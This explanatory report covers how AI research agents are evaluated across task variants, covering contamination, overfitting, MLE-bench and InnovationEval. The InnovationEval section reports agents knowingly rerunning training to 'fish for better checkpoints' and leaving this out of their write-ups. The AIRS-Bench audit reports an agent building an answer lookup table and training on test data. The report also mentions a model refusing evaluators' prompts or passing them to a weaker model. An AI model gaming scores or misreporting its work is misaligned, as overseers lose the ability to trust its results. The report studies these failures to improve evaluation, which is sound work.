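# Evaluating AI Research Automation Across Task Variants and Difficulty Levels

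## What research evaluations measure, and why one task is not enough

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, which includes generating ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Developers and outside evaluators measure progress mainly by giving an AI agent a research task and scoring its output. Forecasters and governments follow the scores because faster AI research would bring more capable systems sooner.

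A research agent is a language model (a system trained to produce text and code) together with a program that lets it read files, run code and submit results. This program is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. The scaffold determines which tools the model can use and what happens after a command fails, so two agents built on the same model can score quite differently. An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also require the system to choose its next action within at least one stage of research, which excludes a chatbot that answers questions while a person directs every step.

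The evaluator builds the task from fairly standard parts, which *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) lists as a research problem, a baseline codebase, a benchmark, fixed training and evaluation data, and metrics. One of its tasks is to make a small language model better at mathematics by training it further. The evaluator also sets a budget of time and computing power. The agent then works in a loop, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes. The agent reads the problem description and the starter code, edits the code, trains a model on the training data, receives a score on separate validation data, and decides what to try next. When the budget runs out, the evaluator scores the agent's best solution on test data that the agent has never seen. A raw figure such as 71% accuracy means little alone, so evaluators usually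 compare it with a baseline, the starting performance that the agent must beat, and a reference, the level that a human expert reached. A suite is a set of tasks run and scored together.

### What AI researchers do all day

Such a task begins after somebody has made many of the important decisions. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Their descriptions of their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Researchers move back and forth between these areas. For example, a researcher who hits a bug while coding an experiment might guess the cause and run a smaller experiment to check the guess before going back to the original one.

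Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter a great deal, yet these seemed to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Two described organising and monitoring jobs on computing clusters as a significant challenge, while those who run small experiments barely mentioned it.

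An evaluation that supplies the goal, data, metric and working code covers building and running experiments and some of the analysis. It leaves out choosing the problem, most communication, and keeping a large training run going. One participant emphasised that much of their work, dealing with faults in large clusters, would never appear in a research paper.

Owen also showed the participants two draft evaluation tasks. In one, an agent had to replace a model's attention mechanism (the component that relates each word to the others) with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, then retrain and test the model. In the other, it had to find a timing bug in code for graphics chips. Five of the eight participants thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments like the first would speed up AI research significantly, and one of them said it would automate 60% of their time.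 Another participant thought the same ability would save a few hours or days in a project of several months. They disagreed about how much other work the task represented.

Four participants suggested testing different variations and difficulties of the same kind of work, so that the conclusion does not depend on one evaluation that happens to match the training data. A high-level task is the general job an evaluation is meant to measure, such as "implement a well-defined experiment" or "make language model training faster". A variant is one concrete version of that task, with its own data, starting code, instructions and limits. A difficulty level is a setting of some feature, such as the amount of code removed, that should make the variant easier or harder.

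Eight interviews are a small sample, and the participants gave their opinions in 2024, when agents could do far less. But their description of the work has held up well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) roughly follows it, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) expands on earlier breakdowns with a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. When OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents into those categories, high-level planning was still a minimal share. Among successful jobs that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to step in at least once. A good score on a coding-heavy research task still covers the coding part of the job much better than the other parts.

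### How a high score can mislead

Even within the part it covers, a single task can give the wrong impression. The model may have trained on similar material, the developers may have tuned the agent to the task, or the agent's solution may fit only the data the agent could see. People call all three overfitting, which means performing well on the cases used for training or tuning but less well on new cases of the same kind. They happen at different times and need different checks.

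A test is contaminated when its tasks, answers or close variants of either appear in a model's training data, or when the model retrieves them during the test. For example, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Training-data similarity is a broader concept that describes how closely a task resembles the model's training data, even if the model never saw a copy of the task.

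Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for matching strings of text, which catches little beyond near-verbatim copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the problem, and synthetic data derived from it as material that may survive the search. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are items with different wording but the same underlying problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The researchers found at least one duplicate of every exercise in a well-known set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

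They then trained the model on rewritten versions of half the questions in a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not practised, rose from 66% to about 86%. Accuracy on a related puzzle set did not change, but this is weak evidence because the model scored near chance there. Training on texts that merely looked similar to the test puzzles, without duplicating them, gave no real gain. The improvement came from practice on the same kind of problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) offer an intuition for this in *Measuring AI Reasoning*: a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can answer the next by something like muscle memory.

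The same thing can happen with research tasks. Suppose an evaluator writes a fresh codebase for training an image classifier and keeps it off the internet. The task is still familiar, because thousands of public repositories contain the usual recipe. Knowing that recipe is part of a researcher's competence, so the score has some value, but it is a poor guide to work for which no recipe exists. One of Owen's participants made a similar distinction when asked about "well-defined" experiments, saying that an agent that needs relevant examples in its training data would be less useful than one that can work from documentation, since novel research is unlikely to have such examples.

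Developers can also build knowledge of a task into an agent's scaffold. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) describes an agent that led the rankings on a web-browsing test partly because its developers had hard-coded routines for the test's tasks. For example, the agent reached user profiles on the test's copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This was not improper, because the developers aimed to handle tasks known in advance, but the ranking was not a measure of general web skill.

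Software now does some of this tuning automatically. A second model reads the agent's failures, rewrites the scaffold, and keeps the version that scores best. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in a simulated household, where an agent has to find and move objects. The automatic process expanded one scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503, and success reached 100%. The new scaffold contained a table of where objects usually are and a set of fixed rules, and it never called the language model.

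To separate such shortcuts from real improvement, they compare four scores: the original scaffold (S₀), the tuned scaffold (S₁), the original given as much computation as the tuned one uses (Sc), and the tuned scaffold with its detected shortcuts disabled (Sd). The total gain then splits exactly:

S₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − Sd) + (Sc − S₀) + (Sd − Sc)

The first bracket is overfitting and the next is the effect of extra computation. The remainder is an upper bound on real improvement, because some shortcuts may have escaped detection. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method with statistically significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The benchmarks covered mathematics, software, creativity and household tasks, so these shares may not hold for research. Other work also points to overfitting. In *Rethinking the Evaluation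 of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), scaffolds tuned on 45 tasks brought no significant gain on 34 held-out tasks from the same benchmark. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that gains on the tuning tasks can become losses on a different benchmark.

**A solution that fits only the visible data.** An agent that tries many ideas against one validation set during a run will eventually find some that do well there by luck. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that used data from six models to search for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

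How often this happens depends on the set-up. Bertran and colleagues ran agents on eight datasets and found little overfitting in ordinary runs. When they gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some apparent overfitting is due to unreliable measurement. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) used separate data for training, guiding the search and picking the final solution, and hid the answers in the last two sets from the agent. Results then kept improving with more computation, and they concluded that the overfitting in earlier reports came from noisy evaluation.

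Hidden test data will expose a solution that fits only the visible data. The evaluator needs new variants of the task to detect whether a system scored well because the task was familiar or its scaffold was tuned to it, since familiarity and tuning help just as much on the hidden data.

### What can vary

| Feature | Examples of settings |
|---|---|
| Wording | The original description, or the same problem in other words |
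| Data | The usual dataset, or another of the same kind |
| Starting code | A complete program, one with functions missing, or an empty folder |
| Hints | None, a sentence naming a useful idea, or detailed pseudocode |
| Time | An hour, a day or a week |
| Plan | The full experimental procedure, or only the research question |

Changing a task's wording or data mostly tests a model's familiarity with the task while holding difficulty steady, and changing the other features mostly alters difficulty. These effects are never completely separate. For example, deleting functions from a program makes the task harder, but it may also remove clues that would have helped a model recognise the program.

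Evaluators produce variants in different ways. DiscoGen generates research tasks from interchangeable parts, while InnovationEval relies on unpublished research, which rules out exact copies but leaves very few tasks. How much variants should differ depends on the claim the score is meant to support. *AI Agents That Matter* proposes that held-out cases should differ more from the development cases when the ability being tested is more general. Fresh data of the same type may be enough to support a claim about one narrow task, but a claim about a whole field of work requires holding out entire tasks. Of the eight benchmarks that the paper placed in this broader class, only one did so or planned to.

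### A worked example

Suppose a research agent attempts a public task twenty times and meets the target in sixteen runs, a success rate of 80%. An evaluator then writes nine new variants of the same high-level task, and the agent's success rate on them averages 50%.

The gap shows that 80% was a bad forecast of the agent's performance on those nine variants, but it does not show why. The agent may have been familiar with the public task or tuned to it, or the new variants may be harder. *FML-bench* (2026) subtracts an agent's improvement on test data from its improvement on validation data and treats a positive difference as overfitting. That interpretation is safe only if the two sets are equally hard. Overfitting is also not always the likely cause. Bertran and colleagues cite studies of heavily used machine learning benchmarks in which improvements on the old test data largely carried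 over to new data.

A comparison agent helps separate the effect of harder variants from the effects of familiarity and tuning. It should be an agent that nobody tuned to the public task, using a model that finished training before the task appeared. If its score falls from 60% to 40% on the same nine variants, then about 20 points of the first agent's 30-point drop probably reflect harder variants, which leaves about 10 for familiarity and tuning. If its score stays at 60%, familiarity and tuning may explain the whole 30-point drop. Human experts can serve the same purpose but are more expensive. The subtraction assumes that extra difficulty lowers both agents' scores by about the same number of points, which is often only roughly true.

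The spread of the nine results matters as well. An average of 50% could mean nine results close to 50%, or five at 90% and four at zero. The second pattern suggests that the agent can do the work but something specific, perhaps a missing software library, stops it in four cases. The spread also affects how unusual the public result of 80% is. If the standard deviation among the variants is 30 points, 80% is one standard deviation above the average, and roughly one variant in six would score that high without any contamination. If it is 10 points, chance would be a poor explanation for the public result.

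Finding no gap would reduce the concern about tuning to the one public task. It would do less to rule out familiarity, since all ten versions might be solvable with the same well-known approach.

### Floors, ceilings and repeated attempts

Variants can reveal differences only when the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy for the agents being tested. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that weak and strong agents alike score near zero, and a ceiling effect occurs when it is so easy that they all score near the top. If an agent scores zero at two successive difficulty levels, the evaluator can't tell how much the added difficulty matters. A ceiling effect can also hide a real difference in skill, because two agents that score 99% on the public task may score very differently on a harder one.

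A score of zero needs checking before it is interpreted. Anthropic advises that when a current leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken, and recommends keeping a known working solution to prove that the task can be done. Partial credit raises scores above zero. One of Owen's participants proposed splitting "implement a new attention mechanism" into perhaps fifteen steps, such as writing the code, choosing the settings and running the right experiments, and grading each one.

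A test is saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems. Even before then, once only the hardest items remain unsolved, a large improvement in ability raises the score by only a point or two. According to Anthropic, the software company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

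The number of attempts also changes the score. Agents vary from run to run, and under best-of-k scoring the evaluator allows k attempts and counts the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is pᵏ. An agent with a 75% success rate will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and all three times about 42% of the time. An agent with a 15% success rate will succeed at least once in ten tries about 80% of the time, which matches the invented agent's figure on the public task.

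Best-of-k scoring suits research where results are easy to check, since a scientist can run ten versions of an experiment and keep the one that works. The best attempt has to be chosen using validation data, because the agent would not have test scores in practice. Best-of-k scoring also favours erratic agents. An agent whose graded scores alternate between 20 and 90 averages 55, below a steady agent at 60, but wins 90 to 60 on the best of ten attempts. Two of Owen's participants wanted evaluators to look at reliability, for example by grading both best-case and average performance. Comparisons between variants also require the same number of attempts at each, because ten tries at the public task and one at each new variant would produce a gap in scores even if all the tasks were equally hard and equally new.

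## Rewritten questions and disguised Kaggle competitions: testing for familiarity

A matched rewrite is a variant that changes only the particular item and keeps the high-level task and difficulty the same. The evaluator writes new items to match a public test, gives both sets to the same models and compares the scores. No model has seen the new items, so if they are as hard as the old ones, a lower score on them means the old score was too high.

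The difficult part of rewriting a test question is keeping it as hard as the original. Researchers worked out how to do this with school mathematics, where a question takes minutes to write and has a single right answer. Research tasks take far more work to rewrite, and the best-known attempt changed only the description of each task.

### A new copy of a mathematics test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models were answering over 95% of its test questions correctly. To find out how much of this came from familiarity, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

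Human writers looked at three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with as many steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out every problem on which the two answers differed. This cut the set from 2,108 problems to 1,419. After a further quality audit, the researchers discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with bigger numbers.

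They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- Two old models, whose training data predates GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets. This is weak evidence, since models of that age solve very few such problems.

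Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. It fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked test questions explain only part of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models assigned the text a fairly low probability. It had been trained using a second model that graded each step of a solution, and the researchers suspect that those grades passed on the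 right reasoning for GSM8k without the questions. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though their published training data contains a few GSM8k questions. A developer can also create a gap without any leak, by collecting training data that resembles the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

The strongest models may have shown no gap because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully, or because the models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards better reasoning, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for just one of its models. If they are right, a model can have the whole test in its training data and still score as well on a matched rewrite.

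### Changing names, numbers and clauses

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow, and a set stops being new once it is published. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) automated the rewriting by turning 100 GSM8k questions into templates. Each template has blanks for names and numbers, along with conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. Generating 50 versions of each template produced 50 tests of 100 questions each.

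They also made harder versions. Some added one or two clauses, such as a discount on a phone bill above a certain amount. Others added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Asked how many kiwis he has, OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones.

Accuracy in percent for four of the 25 models:

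| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the 50 scores on rewritten ones. Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a hint of contamination, and more broadly as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

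The evidence for contamination is weaker than it looks. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, not counting any uncertainty from the rewrites. Other researchers argued that the comparison should treat both sets of questions as samples, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the score drops they found on rewritten questions are not statistically significant under this test.

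The much larger drops in the last two columns don't necessarily reflect familiarity with GSM8k, because those questions are no longer matched to the originals. Additional clauses make a problem longer, and an irrelevant clause tests whether the model can ignore a distraction, so a model that had never seen GSM8k could fail both kinds of question.

Questions made from templates also stay closer to the originals than GSM1k's do. A new version of the phone-bill question still needs the same operations in the same order, so a model that had learned the original solution would only have to put in different numbers. GSM1k's questions use new situations, which removes that advantage but makes it harder to be sure that the difficulty is the same.

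### How much close variants differ anyway

The models in these two studies are now old. Current models solve school mathematics easily but still make mistakes on close variants of simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the image.

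The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each.

The stricter measure is very sensitive to rare mistakes. Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four prompts. Suppose a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right. The prompt with the mistake contributes 5/15, so the family scores 33% even though the model was right 96% of the time.

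Kelly and colleagues wrote both the originals and the variants, so comparing them shows how much matched items differ when none has leaked, but doesn't test familiarity. On average the difference is small. Reliability on originals and on variants was within 4.5 points for each of the top 12 models. Individual items can differ much more. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers out of a possible 108, while the other three prompts together produced 11. Reviewers had found nothing wrong with that variant. An evaluator who had written only that one rewrite of a public question would have seen a large gap and attributed it to memorisation.

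Familiarity causes some of the mistakes. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a well-known puzzle even though the prompt had changed a key detail. The overall scores are not typical of easy questions, though, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model on their test panel got wrong.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies rewriting to coding agents as well. To build MaxxBench, Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 public programming tasks and updated the tests to match. Agents that did well on the original tasks scored much lower on the modified ones. This suggests overfitting, but changing a requirement can also make a task harder, and showing that two programming tasks are equally hard is much more difficult than showing the same for two word problems.

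### MLE-bench

For machine learning, the most widely used test of this kind draws on Kaggle, a website that runs public competitions. Each organiser supplies data and a metric, and teams compete to build the model that predicts best. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 finished competitions into tasks for research agents and set aside another seven for developers to practise on.

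An agent receives the competition's description and data and has up to 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so the researchers usually had to hold out part of the public training data as a new test set. They graded the agent's predictions on that set and worked out where the score would have placed on the final human leaderboard.

MLE-bench sorts its competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Twenty-two are low complexity (under two hours), 38 are medium (two to ten hours) and 15 are high (more than ten hours). The estimates assume an engineer working today, and newer methods have made some of the older competitions easier than they were for the original teams.

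The main score is the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. The thresholds are Kaggle's own and depend on how many teams entered:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entered |

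In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent needs to finish in the top 200 for bronze and the top 14 for gold. With 50 teams, 20th place is enough for bronze. The best agent in 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, and won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o with the same scaffold won a medal in 8.7%.

All of this material is public, including winners' accounts of their methods. In early experiments, a version of GPT-4 could recite several rows of Kaggle's famous Titanic passenger dataset after seeing the first few. Chan and colleagues therefore forbid agents from writing predictions from their own knowledge and disqualify code that is more than 60% similar to any of the top public solutions, but an agent can still remember which approach won.

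### Two checks for contamination

To look for this subtler effect, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. They took the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by winners, and calculated the average probability that the underlying model gave to each successive piece of text. They found no correlation between this average and GPT-4o's performance on the competition.

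This counts against a large effect, but the measure is rough. A model also gives high probability to plain, predictable writing that it wasn't trained on. Competitions differ in difficulty for many other reasons, which could hide a modest benefit. And if GPT-4o was trained on nearly all the discussions, familiarity would vary little between competitions.

For their other check, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand to remove the name of the competition, every mention of Kaggle and any text that an agent didn't need. If GPT-4o had been recognising competitions and recalling their solutions, the disguise should have lowered its score. It won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones.

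Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had minimal effect on their results, but allowed that subtler effects were possible. Their results are also consistent with a moderate effect. Given standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, the true drop could have been as large as about 2.4 points, or more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The floor effect applies here again, because an agent that rarely wins medals has few to lose.

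### What the disguise leaves unchanged

A disguised competition has the same data, metric and best solution as the original. For example, MLE-bench includes a competition to predict taxi fares in New York. An agent that never sees the title still gets a table of pick-up points, drop-off points and fares, and it can still use whatever it has learned about predicting fares. Unlike GSM1k, which replaced the problems, MLE-bench replaced only their descriptions, so the null result shows that GPT-4o did not depend on the original descriptions. It is not evidence of how GPT-4o would do on competitions whose solutions nobody had posted.

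Rewording a problem is a weak way to make it new, as the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data showed, and even translating it may not be enough. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes benchmark mathematics problems that appeared in Chinese in the training data of the Nemotron language models, which still learned the answers from them. Some of the Chinese versions asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

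Coding tests have the same weakness. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), experts rewrote the problem statements to be vaguer and more focused on goals, but the reference code was already public. The benchmark's developers therefore compared the agents' code with the reference code and found much less overlap than memorisation would produce.

Researchers have run similar comparisons on MLE-bench. *MLE-STAR* (2025) used a language model to compare its research agent's solutions with 25 discussion posts from seven competitions, and the model judged every solution sufficiently novel. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared an agent's code with 1,350 real solutions to 30 competitions and found the level of similarity expected from independently written programs.

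These checks are good evidence against copying, but they can't detect an agent that remembers the winning idea and writes its own code for it. Chan and colleagues say such reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect. *AgentGA* (2026), which presents another agent for Kaggle competitions, recommends reading the agent's scores as performance given whatever public knowledge the model already has, not as a measure of solving each task from scratch. It is sensible to read MLE-bench scores the same way.

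### Where MLE-bench stands now

Scores have risen much higher since 2024. Many developers now use a subset of 30 competitions, with five of low complexity, 20 of medium and five of high. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported in March 2026 that their agent AIRA₂ won medals on this subset in 72% of runs after 24 hours and 77% after 72 hours. A rival system, CobraAgent, reached 79% in 24 hours, although AIRA₂ ranked higher on the leaderboards on average. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 figure of 16.9%, which covered all 75 competitions. AIRA₂ also ran on eight powerful graphics processors, while the original agents had a single, much weaker one.

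The 2024 checks provide very little evidence about these agents. Chan and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for future models, and public solutions have had more time to enter the newer models' training data. Longer searches may add to the problem. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that trying more ideas could simply give an agent more chances to recall a known solution, and that they can't tell how much of their improvement came from this. Repeating the disguise experiment would be more informative today, because when an agent wins medals in three-quarters of its runs, its medal rate has a lot of room to fall if it relies on recognizing the competitions.

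### Familiarity through downloaded data and models

A research agent can draw on what it downloads as well as what its own language model remembers. For *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers, covering language, mathematics, code, molecules and forecasting. Each task gives the agent a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no starting code, and compares its result with the best published one. They describe the benchmark as uncontaminated, but the tasks use public datasets, and the agents could access the internet and use models that other people had pretrained on large amounts of data.

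AIRA₂ beat the recorded best result on 11 of the 20 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read through the code of its solutions and found problems with five of the 11:

- On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original files, extracted the answers and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78.
- On a test of what pronouns refer to, the agent downloaded the validation data of the original benchmark and trained on it. AIRS-Bench was using that same data as its test.
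- On APPS, a set of programming problems, the agent picked a coding model that had probably trained on APPS or on very similar problems.
- On two tasks about pairs of sentences from a dataset called SICK, it chose models that other people had already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one of the tasks, such a model could give the required answers almost as it was.

The six results that passed the audit were mostly on tasks where the agent trained its models from scratch. Four predicted molecular properties, with errors 8% to 29% lower than the published best, and one forecast demand for shared rides. The sixth was on Winogrande, another pronoun test, and is an exception to the researchers' statement that every winning language or code solution raised a concern. Methods that passed the audit could still be familiar. The agent got its molecular results largely by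 combining published model designs with standard techniques such as averaging several models.

The five doubtful results would need different remedies. New test questions would make the lookup table useless and remove the benefit of having trained on the test. They would make much less difference to the SICK results, because a model that is good at comparing sentences will also be good at comparing new ones. That performance is real, but most of it came from somebody else's training, and the agent only chose the model. Human researchers often choose ready-made models too, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues note a practical case for letting agents build on everything available. An evaluator might accept this when testing whether an agent can get a good result, but should restrict downloads when testing whether it can develop a method. Both kinds of test require reading the code, since the score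 looks the same whether the agent developed a method or chose a ready-made model.

### What a gap proves

If the new items are as hard as the old ones and there are enough of them, a lower score on the new items shows that the old score overstates how well the system handles that kind of problem. It doesn't prove that the test leaked, because training on similar data or choosing a model version by its test score would have the same effect. Phi-2's results on GSM1k show that a system can score lower on new items and still have the skill.

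Finding no gap between scores on the original and rewritten questions shows only that the score did not depend much on having seen those particular items, within the precision of the experiment. A matched rewrite can hardly detect practice on many problems of the same type, which Nwadike and colleagues liken to muscle memory, because such practice helps equally with both sets. FIRE-Bench compares models whose training ended before a task appeared with models whose training ended after, and this method has much the same limit.

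A full matched rewrite of MLE-bench would need new competitions, with new data and no published solutions. Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding recent Kaggle competitions, which would keep exact solutions out of the training data for a while. But in a new competition to predict prices from a table, the methods that won the old ones would still work well.

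## InnovationEval and the CRUX shadow evaluations: one or two unpublished projects

Testing whether an agent can invent a method instead of reusing an old one requires a problem whose solution the model cannot have seen. Such problems are scarce because most come from researchers who have only just solved them, usually after months of work. Some evaluators therefore use only one or two projects and study them closely.

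An unpublished project protects against memorisation much better than new wording or new data, because a model can't remember a finding that nobody had written down when its training ended. A long project also exposes weaknesses that a short task hides, such as abandoning a promising idea after a few hours or leaving most of a week's budget unspent. Much of research also has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that an agent can't choose good hypotheses or realise that it should start over by optimising a metric. With only a couple of projects, experts also have time to read what the agent did. Hambardzumyan and colleagues needed that kind of reading to find that five of AIRA₂'s 11 record results were doubtful.

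### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval is Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently found. Its first version, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, contains one project. The agent must invent a method for post-training, the stage that comes after a language model has learned from a large body of text.

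The reference is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. SDPO uses the same model for both roles. The teacher receives feedback on a failed attempt, such as an error message, and the student learns to match the teacher's better-informed predictions without receiving that feedback. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, too late to be in the training data of the two models that Epoch AI set out to test.

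The evaluation ran as follows:

1. Epoch AI gave the agent starting code and a strong existing method as the baseline, and asked for a new technique that would beat it.
2. The agent received 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep eight graphics processors busy for about 16 days. A sandbox blocked access to the internet.
3. The agent came up with its own ideas and tested them in the usual loop until it succeeded or gave up.
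4. The evaluators compared the agent's improvement with SDPO's, and read the agent's work to see where the improvement came from.

The result is a share of SDPO's gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline.

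Both agents made their results look better than they were. Once they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and took advantage of the random differences between them. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

Reporting the best of several runs can produce a large false gain. If ten runs of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best will be about 1.5 points above their average. In the invented example, that is 15% of SDPO's gain. Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring the finished method many times. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, about a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, reports scores from 200 runs of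 each solution. That is practical for a tiny classifier, but not when a single training run takes many GPU-hours. In a larger project, evaluators could instead rerun the final method a few times and ignore the agent's best figure.

The agents' write-ups had similar faults. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol left them out. Both described their mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the agents' research, which removes part of the benefit of delegating it.

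Fable 5's result may also be a less reliable measure of the underlying model's abilities than Sol's is. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused some evaluators' prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

### When the model already knows the answer

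Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch AI ran them anyway, and in a separate experiment it gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Agent's model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
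| Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score of any agent, but below SDPO |
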